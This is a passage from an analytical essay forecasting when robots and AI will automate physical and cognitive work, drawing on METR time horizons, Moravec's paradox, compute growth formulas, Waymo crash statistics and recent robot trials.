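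The part about data is better supported. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' results support the claim that a somewhat better base model adds little, and general models remain weakest at tasks that depend on precise contact.

Astra's skill may have come partly from robot data. Playground believes leading developers are now fine-tuning their models for robots, because GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, while some other new models stay close to the trend. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, points instead to a jump in spatial reasoning, shown by the detailed 3D models Astra could build. Both explanations fit the scores. If Playground is right, some of the apparent carry-over comes from ordinary robot training at a company with a much larger budget.

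### What carry-over does to a growth rate

Counting in doublings a year, the rate of progress on a robot task can be written as

r = s + kg

where s is the improvement from robot data and robot-specific methods, g is the improvement in general models, and k is the share of g that carries over to the task. Suppose s is 1 and g is 3. A task with a k of 0.5 improves by 2.5 doublings a year and one with a k of 0.1 by 1.3. If general models stopped improving, both would slow to 1. Measuring r alone can't show which part is responsible, and the coding comparison suggests that k isn't constant even for the same set of tests.

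Playground's index shows how much gains in general models can change a forecast for robots. For two years, the leading policy's odds of outscoring π0, the best policy of October 2024, doubled about every five months. Since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks, mostly because of general models, while specialised robot models have stayed on the slower trend. Over a year, the slower pace would multiply the odds by about 5 and the faster one by about 1,350. The faster pace is estimated from less than three months of data, and two model releases eight days apart account for much of the acceleration.

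The slower trend isn't a clean measure of s either, because most specialised policies also start from a pretrained general model. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, changing the base model made each demonstration worth three to four times as much. Anyone tracking sample efficiency would record that as progress in control, even though the robot data and the method of learning movements hadn't changed.

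The same problem affects compute. When a frontier model controls a robot arm directly, a single release closes the gap in training compute between robot models and frontier models, without any robotics company buying more chips.

A growth rate for control therefore applies only to a particular kind of task and depends on an assumed rate of progress in general models. For sorting objects according to an unfamiliar instruction, progress in general models probably matters most. For inserting a plug, demonstrations and robot-specific training still matter more, so a forecast based on reasoning benchmarks would probably be too optimistic.

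## Whether perception and control progress more slowly than reasoning

Better methods have cut the compute needed to recognise photographs about as quickly as they have cut the compute needed to predict text. The table compares the main regression estimates for images (Erdil and Besiroglu) and text (Ho and colleagues) with Dorner's rates for learning control.

| Task | What a fixed result needs less of | Halving time | Range |
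|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising photographs | Training compute | 9 months | 4 to 25 months (95% interval) |
| Predicting text | Training compute | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% interval) |
| Playing Atari games | Practice steps | 10 to 18 months | depends on the target score |
| Moving simulated bodies, positions known | Practice steps | 11 months on average | 5 to 24 months across tasks |

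The first two rates are so close that they would produce only a twofold difference after ten years. But at the ends of the intervals, language methods could be improving 5.6 times as fast as vision methods, counted in doublings, or vision methods 3.6 times as fast as language methods. The estimates therefore provide no evidence that perception progresses more slowly, but they are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

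Hernandez and Brown came closer to a like-for-like comparison by retraining old systems for both kinds of task. Efficiency doubled every 16 months for images and every 6 months for translation. However, the translation result covers only three years and ends with the Transformer, an unusually valuable invention that dominates the result.

The rates for control measure how much practice a system needs instead of how much compute, so they can't be ranked against the rates for perception and reasoning. Researchers can reduce the practice needed by using more compute on each step, as the retuned Atari algorithm showed.

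### Time horizons

Total progress, which includes the effects of more compute and data, is easier to put on a common scale. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes with 50% probability. It doesn't measure how long the model works, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

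METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, α reflects the model's ability, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the horizon h is 2^(α/β). Substituting h for α gives

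ln(p / (1 − p)) = β log₂(h / t)

On METR's original software tasks, β averages about 0.6. At that value, a model with a one-hour horizon has a 65% chance of completing a half-hour task, 35% for a two-hour task and 14% for an eight-hour task.

These percentages are averages over tasks that differ a lot. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come mostly from contractors who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for someone who knows the code.

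### Computer use, driving and video

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the measure beyond METR's own software tasks, using published scores on other benchmarks and measured or estimated human completion times. Where a benchmark reported only one overall score, METR assumed that β was 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
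|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and software | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla's Full Self-Driving) | measured by a different method | about 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | not meaningful | not meaningful |

Computer use was far behind software but improved at about the same rate. The gap of 40 to 100 times equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years at one doubling every four months. This lag would stay the same as long as the rates remained equal. Someone who looked only at the 2025 scores could easily have mistaken it for slower progress.

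Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the delay. OSWorld, the benchmark that uses screen images, found them in more than 75% of the failures it sampled, often after the model had described the right steps. But models also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's structure as text, so clicking is probably not the whole explanation.

Driving horizons grew more slowly than software horizons. If software horizons double every four months and driving horizons every 20, the ratio between them grows about fivefold each year. METR estimated driving horizons from Tesla owners' reports of how far their cars drove between disengagements, when the driver takes over. It converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If disengagements come at random with an average of k hours between them, the chance of driving t hours without one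 is e^(−t/k). That chance is 50% when t is k × ln 2, or 0.69k, so a car that averages ten hours between disengagements has a horizon of 6.9 hours.

The 20-month figure reflects one company's cars and the habits of the people who drive them. Owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well, and they may take over when the car would have driven correctly without them. METR considers it a bigger problem that Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary data, is probably far ahead of Tesla. The figure also combines perception with control, so it can't show which of the two is limiting the cars' performance.

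Clip length is a poor measure of how hard a video question is. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and 67.4% on clips of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but a person with a video player could skip through most of the footage. METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions labelled with the length of the relevant segments and found no clear relationship between segment length and success.

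METR suspects that a long software task contains many steps that can each go wrong, while answering a question about a long video may take only a few steps. This comparison therefore has no usable time horizon for perception, and the history of ImageNet is still the best evidence of how fast perception has progressed.

METR's choice of benchmarks may also make rates of progress look more alike than they are. Test designers tend to pick tasks on which they expect progress soon, and tasks that are easy to score are also easy to train on. Only two benchmarks, both about computer use, had short horizons, so the comparison can't establish that areas where AI starts far behind usually improve as fast as others.

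### How firm the software rate is

The software trend has since sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months on largely software tasks, with horizons of up to 27 hours. These updates don't cover driving or computer use, so the comparison between domains still uses data from 2025.

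The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is too small to explain a gap of 40 to 100 times. The choice of tasks affects the rate more. When METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

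Equal growth in time horizons may also not reflect equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty vary freely with the time a task takes humans, and found that software tasks hardly get harder for AI as that time rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In 2025, horizons were minutes long for computer use and an hour or more for software. If the difficulty of computer-use tasks also hardly rises over some range of lengths, some of the growth in their horizons required less progress than the same growth in software.

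Reasoning doesn't advance evenly either. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at this kind of task, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. It may be easier to check whether a robot has sorted objects into marked bins than whether a researcher has chosen the right thing to study, so how easily success can be checked could matter as much to progress as whether a task is physical.

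### Software, robots and driving on one scale

Robot manipulation has no time-horizon measurements, but the odds of success on a fixed task allow a rough comparison with software. In METR's formula, each doubling of the horizon multiplies these odds by e^0.6, or 1.8. The software horizon has doubled 2.8 times a year since 2023, which multiplies the odds by 5.3 a year. Yang and colleagues' robot ratings rose by 171 points a year, which multiplies the odds by 2.7 a year. If a car rarely fails, doubling the time between failures doubles its odds of finishing a given short trip, so a 20-month doubling time multiplies the odds by 1.5 a year.

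| Task | Period | Yearly factor in the odds of success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2023 to January 2026 | 5.3 | 3.9 to 7.8 |
| Simulated robot manipulation | December 2022 to October 2026 | 2.7 | 1.9 to 3.9 |
| Driving, Tesla | up to 2025 | 1.5 | none given |

On this measure, control progressed more slowly than software. The software interval leaves out uncertainty in β, which could raise or lower the software figure. But METR's curve averages over tasks that a model always solves and tasks it never solves, so it probably understates the improvement on the tasks in between.

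Robots may now be progressing faster than software, but four months of data can't show whether they are. Since June 2026 the odds for robots have grown about 33-fold a year, with an interval from 3-fold to more than 300-fold. That interval includes the 7.4-fold a year that a 3.6-month doubling time gives for software.

The same calculation is a poor measure of progress in perception. The best ImageNet accuracy rose from 56.5% in 2012 to 90.2% in 2021, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by only 1.2 a year. But many of the remaining errors are on ambiguous or wrongly labelled photographs, and better vision would not fix them.

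### Slower progress without slower algorithms

Time horizons and odds depend on both better methods and more compute, so slower overall growth in them doesn't have to mean slower research. Tadepalli cites work by Whitfill and colleagues (2025) that splits the growth of time horizons into compute and software. Growth rates for language models give a rough estimate of this split. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings, and better methods have added the equivalent of about 1.4 more doublings a year. If every doubling of effective compute lengthens the horizon by the same factor, compute accounts for about 62% of the growth.

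If a car benefited from the same methods but its computer improved only as fast as operations per watt, by a factor of about 1.4 a year (0.5 doublings), its effective compute would double 1.9 times a year instead of 3.7. If on-board computing power were the only limit, the car's horizon would grow at about half the software rate, or 1.4 doublings a year. Tesla's grew at 0.6 doublings a year, so even this generous allowance for hardware explains only part of the difference. The calculation also leaves out reinforcement learning and longer answers, which have helped language models more than they could help a car that has only milliseconds to respond.

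### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known reason to expect sensing and movement to lag behind reasoning. In the book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that computers could play draughts or pass intelligence tests at an adult level but couldn't see or move as well as a one-year-old. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution has been improving sensing and movement for up to a billion years, but abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000.
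2. Skills that evolution has improved for longer rely on better methods in the brain, which are harder for engineers to match.
3. Machines will therefore match people at sensing and movement last.

The conclusion follows only if engineers have to match the brain's methods, but they could make up for worse methods with more compute or data. The argument is also about the order in which machines reach human level at different skills. That order depends on how far machines are from human level at each skill, as well as how fast they improve. Machines could improve at reasoning and movement at the same rate and still reach human level at movement decades later.

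Moravec later estimated how much computing power the brain's methods would require, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^6 × 10 × 100, or a billion instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10^14 instructions per second.

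*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) reaches a similar figure by counting synapse firings. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, each firing between 1 and 100 times a second, and each firing does roughly the work of one multiplication and addition. That gives 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second. Nvidia's Thor module for robots is within this range, at about 5 × 10^14 operations per second in 8-bit format. An instruction, a synapse firing and an 8-bit operation aren't equivalent, but a shortage of raw arithmetic no longer looks like the main reason robots are clumsy.

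### Erdil's version of the argument

Erdil estimates that training a human brain takes 10^23 to 10^25 operations over the first 30 years of life, or about a billion seconds. The largest AI models have used more compute than that, and far more data than a person takes in, but they still do worse than people at some tasks. Erdil concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for those tasks.

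Evolution can't have stored the finished skills in our genes. The human genome holds less than one gigabyte, while Erdil estimates that the brain's adjustable connections hold about 100 terabytes. Evolution could therefore shape only the brain's design, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and each person has to learn the rest.

Erdil also changes Moravec's second premise, arguing that an old skill should be hard to match only if getting better at it greatly helped animals survive and reproduce. Simple communication is ancient, for instance, but an animal gains little by communicating well among others that communicate badly. Computers exchange information much faster than people do, which Moravec's argument from age alone wouldn't predict.

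To identify heavily optimised skills, Erdil suggests looking at how much people differ after the same amount of practice. The best mathematicians may be ten times as productive as ordinary ones, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as everyone else's, because natural selection has removed most of the variation. People judge a skill such as walking to be easy because nearly everyone does it well. This uniformity is weak evidence that movement is heavily optimised, since almost everyone practises walking from infancy and few people practise mathematics nearly as much. Erdil's test requires equal practice, which is difficult to achieve.

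Erdil used the argument in December 2024 to predict that AI would automate software engineering, abstract research and writing before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. The rapid growth in software horizons since then fits the prediction. But software also has plentiful training data and answers that a computer can check, so one could have made the same prediction without considering evolution.

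### Has anyone tested the paradox?

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox, which holds that tasks easy for people tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa. A test would need a sample of all tasks, with a measure of how hard each is for people and for machines. AI researchers mostly discuss tasks that are hard for one and easy for the other. They rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices.

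Ignoring some tasks could create a false pattern. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, so that difficulty for people does not predict difficulty for machines. If researchers ignore the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for machines, and the paradox appears to hold without exception.

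This is a strong objection to the popular version, which holds that whatever people find hard is easy for AI. It is a weaker objection to Erdil's version, which selects skills by their evolutionary history and could be tested on a list of jobs chosen in advance.

Narayanan also points to computer vision, which people cited as an example of the paradox until deep learning greatly improved object recognition around 2012. The main ideas already existed in the 1980s, but researchers had only recently begun to use graphics chips for AI. Moravec's retina estimate fits this history, since it implies that good computer vision wasn't possible until computers were powerful enough. But the breakthrough counts against treating perception and movement as one group that machines will master last. Vision evolved at least as early as walking, and the compute needed for image recognition has fallen about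 as fast as the compute needed for text.

Narayanan also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill, because reasoning about open-ended problems needs common sense, which is as much a product of experience as sight is. On this view, chess was easy for AI because it has fixed rules and clear results, while law is hard because nobody can score millions of legal arguments automatically. METR's results on evaluation design support the point about scoring. But time horizons of more than a day on software tasks make it harder to argue that AI reasoning works only in narrow settings such as chess.

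### Data, investment and reliability

A shortage of data would also make robots lag. Lambert (2023), in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, argued that developers can scrape text from the internet but have to build datasets for robots. Robots that people already use, such as vacuum cleaners and cars, could supply more data to improve robots, which would then reach more users. Xiaomi's experiment, in which eight times as much data raised success at chores from 53% to 75%, supports this explanation.

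A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, however. A child who is awake for twelve hours a day has about 22,000 hours of experience by age five, while Xiaomi trained its final model on more than 100,000 hours of people handling objects. The hours aren't equivalent, because the child has a sense of touch and chooses what to try, but the child still seems to learn much more from each one, as we would expect from Erdil's argument. Data and evolution can both contribute, since a learner with worse algorithms needs more examples and few are available in robotics.

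The effect of investment is harder to separate from the other causes. Robot models have used about one hundredth of the training compute of the largest AI models, but many come from companies that could afford more. Low spending may have slowed robotics, or companies may have spent little because they expected slow progress. Narayanan's account of vision shows that a field can look intrinsically difficult when researchers mainly lack the right hardware.

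Users also demand more reliability from machines that move. A programmer can run the tests and ask for another attempt, but a car that misjudges a junction may not get a second chance. With β at 0.6, a model's horizon at 99% success is about one two-hundredth of its horizon at 50%, so a model with a one-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 18 seconds. That figure is an extrapolation, because METR considers 99% horizons too hard to measure accurately with its present tasks. A stricter standard makes driving look far behind software even if the two improve equally fast. But the difference in standards doesn't explain Tesla's 20-month doubling time, because METR measured driving and software at the same 50% level.

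The acceleration in mid-2026, if it lasts, helps to distinguish these explanations. Human evolution and the reliability users expect from robots didn't change that summer, so neither can explain a sudden rise in the rate of progress. General models did change, and they brought abilities learned largely outside robotics. Evolution may still help explain why inserting a plug remains harder for those models than picking up an object described in an instruction, but it doesn't determine how fast they improve.

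## From rates of progress to dates of automation

To turn a growth rate into a date, a forecaster also has to estimate how much more progress a task needs. Suppose developers could automate a task with R times the effective compute they have for it today. If hardware improves by a factor of h each year, spending grows by s and algorithms improve by a, then effective compute grows by (h × s × a)^t in t years. Setting this equal to R and taking logarithms gives

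t = ln R / ln(h × s × a)

Genewein and colleagues use 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms. These multiply to 11.25, which they round down to 10 to be cautious. The table uses the unrounded figure. The values of R and the slower rate for algorithms in the last row are only examples.

| What grows | Yearly factor | Years if R = 100 | Years if R = 1,000 | Years if R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
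| Hardware alone | 1.5 | 11.4 | 17.0 | 22.7 |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Hardware, algorithms and spending | 11.25 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Hardware, with algorithms at only 1.5 | 2.25 | 5.7 | 8.5 | 11.4 |

Better chips alone would take 17 years to provide a thousandfold increase. Adding better algorithms cuts this to 4.6 years, and adding growing budgets as well cuts it to 2.9. The last row resembles a robot with a fixed power limit, where spending more can't add computing power. Its estimate of 8.5 years is probably too low, because it assumes that chips improve by a factor of 1.5 a year, which is the rate per dollar. Using the rate per watt, a factor of 1.4, gives 9.3 years. Nvidia's robot modules improved by a factor of only 1.2 a year, excluding gains from format changes and higher power limits, and using that rate gives 11.8 years.

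A tenfold error in R moves the date by one year in the fastest case and by 5.7 years in the slowest. Errors in the growth rates also shift the date more when growth is slow. If a is somewhere between 2 and 6, a thousandfold increase takes 2.2 to 3.4 years with growing budgets and 3.1 to 6.3 years without them.

Genewein and colleagues also work out that if budgets stopped growing, the compute cost of a fixed piece of AI work would still fall at least fourfold a year. A job that costs $1 billion today would therefore cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Their report excludes forecasts about general robotics.

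### How much more compute a task needs

R is harder to estimate than the growth rates. Estimating it requires a scaling law for the task itself and a clear standard for success, and few physical tasks have either. Suppose a system's failure rate falls as compute to the power of −b. Cutting failures tenfold then takes 10^(1/b) times as much compute. That is 100 times if b is 0.5, 100,000 times if b is 0.2 and 10 billion times if b is 0.1. At growth of 2.25 times a year, the wait is 6, 14 or 28 years, so a forecaster who hasn't measured b could easily be wrong by a decade.

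People also misjudge which tasks are hard. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he chose tasks such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter because he thought they required a sense of touch. Physical Intelligence's robots did them with cameras alone after training on more demonstrations, though they succeeded only about half the time. The designer says he "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do.

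The opposite mistake is to measure progress on a task that is unusually easy for machines. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, cites a rough calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that computers of the early 1990s would already have had time horizons of hours or days if measured on chess. Someone who took chess as a guide to reasoning in general would have estimated R far too low.

### When the inputs depend on each other

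The formula treats h, s and a as separate numbers, but a change in one can change the others. If budgets stop growing and nothing else changes, the thousandfold increase takes 4.6 years instead of 2.9. But stalled budgets can also slow algorithmic progress, because some methods save more compute in larger training runs and researchers with less new compute can run fewer experiments. If algorithmic progress slows to 1.5 times a year as a result, the increase takes 8.5 years, and a forecaster who changed only s would miss most of the delay.

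A formula with constant rates can also give a date that is too late, because the rate a rises over time if AI systems speed up AI research. Genewein and colleagues think this feedback could in principle make growth faster than exponential, though they expect some kind of friction to slow it eventually.

A task may also be limited by something other than compute. If a robot needs 100 times as many demonstrations as its developer has, and the developer doubles the number every year, collecting enough will take 6.6 years however fast chips improve. Other limits are physical. According to Rivière and Denain, the best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery. A robot that connects cables inside a computer case needs a hand small enough to fit.

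### From a test score to a job

A system can pass a test and still be unable to do the job the test represents. Ho gives email as an example. Language models write good emails much faster than people, but they often don't know what two colleagues agreed in the corridor or which invitations the sender would like to refuse. Giving a model that information might mean recording conversations at work, which raises privacy and security problems that a better model wouldn't solve. Epoch AI's *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) similarly concludes that tests based on real digital work are too self-contained to indicate full automation.

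*AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a well-known example from medicine. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Jobs also require more reliability than most tests do. If a machine senses, decides and acts, and each stage works 99% of the time, the whole machine works about 97% of the time (0.99³), assuming the failures are independent. This is close to the worst case of exactly 97%, in which no two stages ever fail on the same occasion. If the three stages always failed together, the machine would work 99% of the time.

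Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% cuts failures by a factor of ten. A robot that handles 1,000 parts a day would go from ten failures a day to one. For the whole robot to reach 99.9%, each of its three stages would have to fail only about once in 3,000 attempts.

Between late 2022 and October 2026, the odds of success in simulated manipulation grew an average of 2.7-fold a year. Raising a robot's success rate from 96% to 99.9% means raising its odds of success from 24:1 to 999:1, a 42-fold improvement. This would take roughly 3.8 years at the average pace, or just over one year at the much faster pace since June 2026. Both estimates assume that the last few failures are no harder to remove than the earlier ones. They may well be harder, since they tend to come from unusual situations with little training data.

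### Waiting for the weakest part

A machine that has to sense, decide and act can't do its job until all three parts are good enough. If its decisions will be good enough in 2.9 years and its movements in 8.5, the machine will be ready in 8.5 years at the earliest, even if decisions improve faster. A forecast should also allow time for getting the parts to work together, the problem Brundage raised.

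Reliability follows the same pattern. If perception and decisions each succeed 99.9% of the time but movement succeeds only 90% of the time, the machine succeeds in 89.8% of attempts. Perfecting both perception and decisions would raise this only to 90%, while improving movement to 99% would raise it to 98.8%.

The argument is weaker when one part can make up for another. If the robot's camera detects nine in ten failed grasps and the robot retries those once, a 90% success rate becomes 98.1% with no improvement in movement. Retrying doesn't help if the first failure does permanent damage, such as when the robot drops a glass and it breaks. Similarly, the robots that inserted keys without touch sensors used vision instead.

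Employers can also have a person do the part of a job that machines do worst. Rivière and Denain describe Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that stows and picks goods at close to human speed and calls for help with items it can't handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers by itself, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. This way, a company can automate most of a job years before a machine can do all of it.

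### Robots in commercial use

Rivière and Denain assessed 14 tasks in February 2026. The table groups them by how far the best robot had got.

| Stage | Navigation | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|
| In full commercial use | Underwater inspection | Picking and placing varied warehouse items |
| In limited use | Delivering food, carrying a person through a building | None |
| Works in the laboratory | None | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
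| Severe limits in the laboratory | None | Connecting cables in a computer, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Early research | None | Assembling furniture, cooking simple meals |

Companies were using robots for all three navigation tasks but for only one of the 11 handling tasks. Both groups require physical action, so it is too simple to say that decisions are automated first and action later. Rivière and Denain's explanation is that navigation tolerates small errors. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation also involves no contact forces, and navigation skills learned in simulation transfer more reliably to real robots.

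Robots handle objects well enough for commercial use where the owner controls the setting. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels passed quality checks. Towels are much more uniform than a family's laundry, however. Speed mattered less than reliability. Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but they can make up for much of the difference by working 20 hours a day.

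Homes are harder because the objects and their positions keep changing. Robots fail at 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). AI agents fail about one time in three, according to the same index (Stanford HAI, 2026). The two rates come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't measure the gap between physical and digital work. Both also predate the rapid improvement in robot control since the summer.

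### Driverless taxis

Driving is the clearest case of a machine sensing, deciding and acting for paying customers with nobody at the controls. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The total through September 2025 was 127 million, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo's cars drove more miles in the nine months after September 2025 than in all the years before.

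Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Human drivers set a strict standard. At 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, a person completes a five-mile trip without one about 99.9999% of the time. No robot hand is close to that reliable, though a failure such as dropping a towel doesn't injure anyone.

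The figure for serious crashes is less precise than the others. Waymo had 55 fewer than expected, or about 3 instead of 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The figure for all injuries is much more precise because it comes from about 180 Waymo crashes.

Waymo calculated these results itself, but it used crash reports that the law requires and published the data for others to check. It adjusted the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the human rate for all injuries to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police, and the result depends partly on that adjustment. It made no such adjustment for serious crashes, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse. The human rates exclude freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has mapped. The results therefore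 don't show that the cars could drive safely on a country road in snow.

Waymo's safety advantage changed little while its service grew. Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes over 220 million miles through March, the same reduction as in June and in an earlier update. These totals are cumulative, so a recent improvement would show up slowly. Still, Waymo seems to have expanded mainly by putting cars that were already good enough on more streets. A forecast based only on the rate of technical improvement would have missed that expansion, as would one based on the 20-month doubling time of Tesla's driver-assistance system.

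### Ninety-six per cent on a production line

Factory robots are at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) describes as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) reports on a trial at working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot, had to take metal brackets from bins of loose parts, in the order the line needed them, and put each in the right container. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%.

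Google DeepMind hasn't published the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. It also isn't clear whether the 96% success rate is for single parts or complete sets. If it is for single parts and the errors are independent, the robot would fill a set of ten correctly only 66% of the time. A worker would then have to check every set, which might take about as long as filling it. The trial shows that a general-purpose robot can do useful work in a factory, but 96% is well below the reliability of the warehouse robots already in use.

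### Decisions first, or a sudden catch-up

Many forecasters expect AI to automate decisions well before physical work. The formula supports this forecast if software developers can keep adding compute and robot designers can't. In the example, that difference alone separates the two dates by 1.7 years, and slower algorithmic progress for robots would widen the gap to more than five years. Moravec's paradox and the slower growth of control measured up to mid-2026 also support the forecast. Genewein and colleagues expect cheap AI to turn much of today's automatable mental work into a commodity, even if the best models stop improving. Ho notes that, by some measures, people can do roughly 35% of tasks in the US economy remotely. Automating only those would leave about two-thirds of tasks.

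The rival expectation is that physical work will lag for a while and then catch up quickly. Robot developers can afford far more training compute than they use. Suppose a task needs 1,000 times the training compute now in use, and developers could buy 100 times as much today but lack the data to use it. Once they have the data, they need only a further tenfold increase, which takes less than a year at a growth rate of 11.25 times a year. Almost all of the wait is for data, and the slow growth of robot models before then would not indicate that a jump was coming. General models could have a similar effect by reducing the robot data needed.

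Recent results fit this second expectation. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists tasks on which Gemini Robotics 2.5 improved on an earlier model. Success at closing a toolbox rose from 0% to 93%, at taking down a hanging cup from 29% to 75%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%. These examples seem chosen to impress, since success rates typically rose by 30 to 100% in relative terms across more than 200 tasks. The 0% baseline for sweeping is also doubtful, because Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the July model a 32% success rate on a dustpan task, though apparently with a different set-up.

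Part of any sudden catch-up may come from how errors compound over a long job. If a job has 20 steps and each works 90% of the time, a robot finishes the job 12% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 98% of the time. Steady improvement in each step can therefore take a robot from nearly useless to nearly ready within a few years, which would look like a sudden change to an observer who saw only finished jobs.

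Most of the evidence for catch-up comes from tasks on which robots went from rarely succeeding to often succeeding. Commercial use usually starts at success rates above 99%, and nobody has yet shown that general models or large new datasets get robots from frequent success to that level quickly. Robots could therefore catch up abruptly on tests but enter workplaces gradually, starting with tasks where failure has minor consequences and the robot can try again.

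The expectation that decisions will be automated first also has a weakness, because many decisions are open-ended. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. A robot that sorts brackets might therefore be ready before software that can run a research project, even though the robot also has to control its movements.

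### Organisations and rules

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. For example, AI may well find new drug candidates faster, but clinical trials still take years. They want institutions to look for faster ways to test drugs safely.

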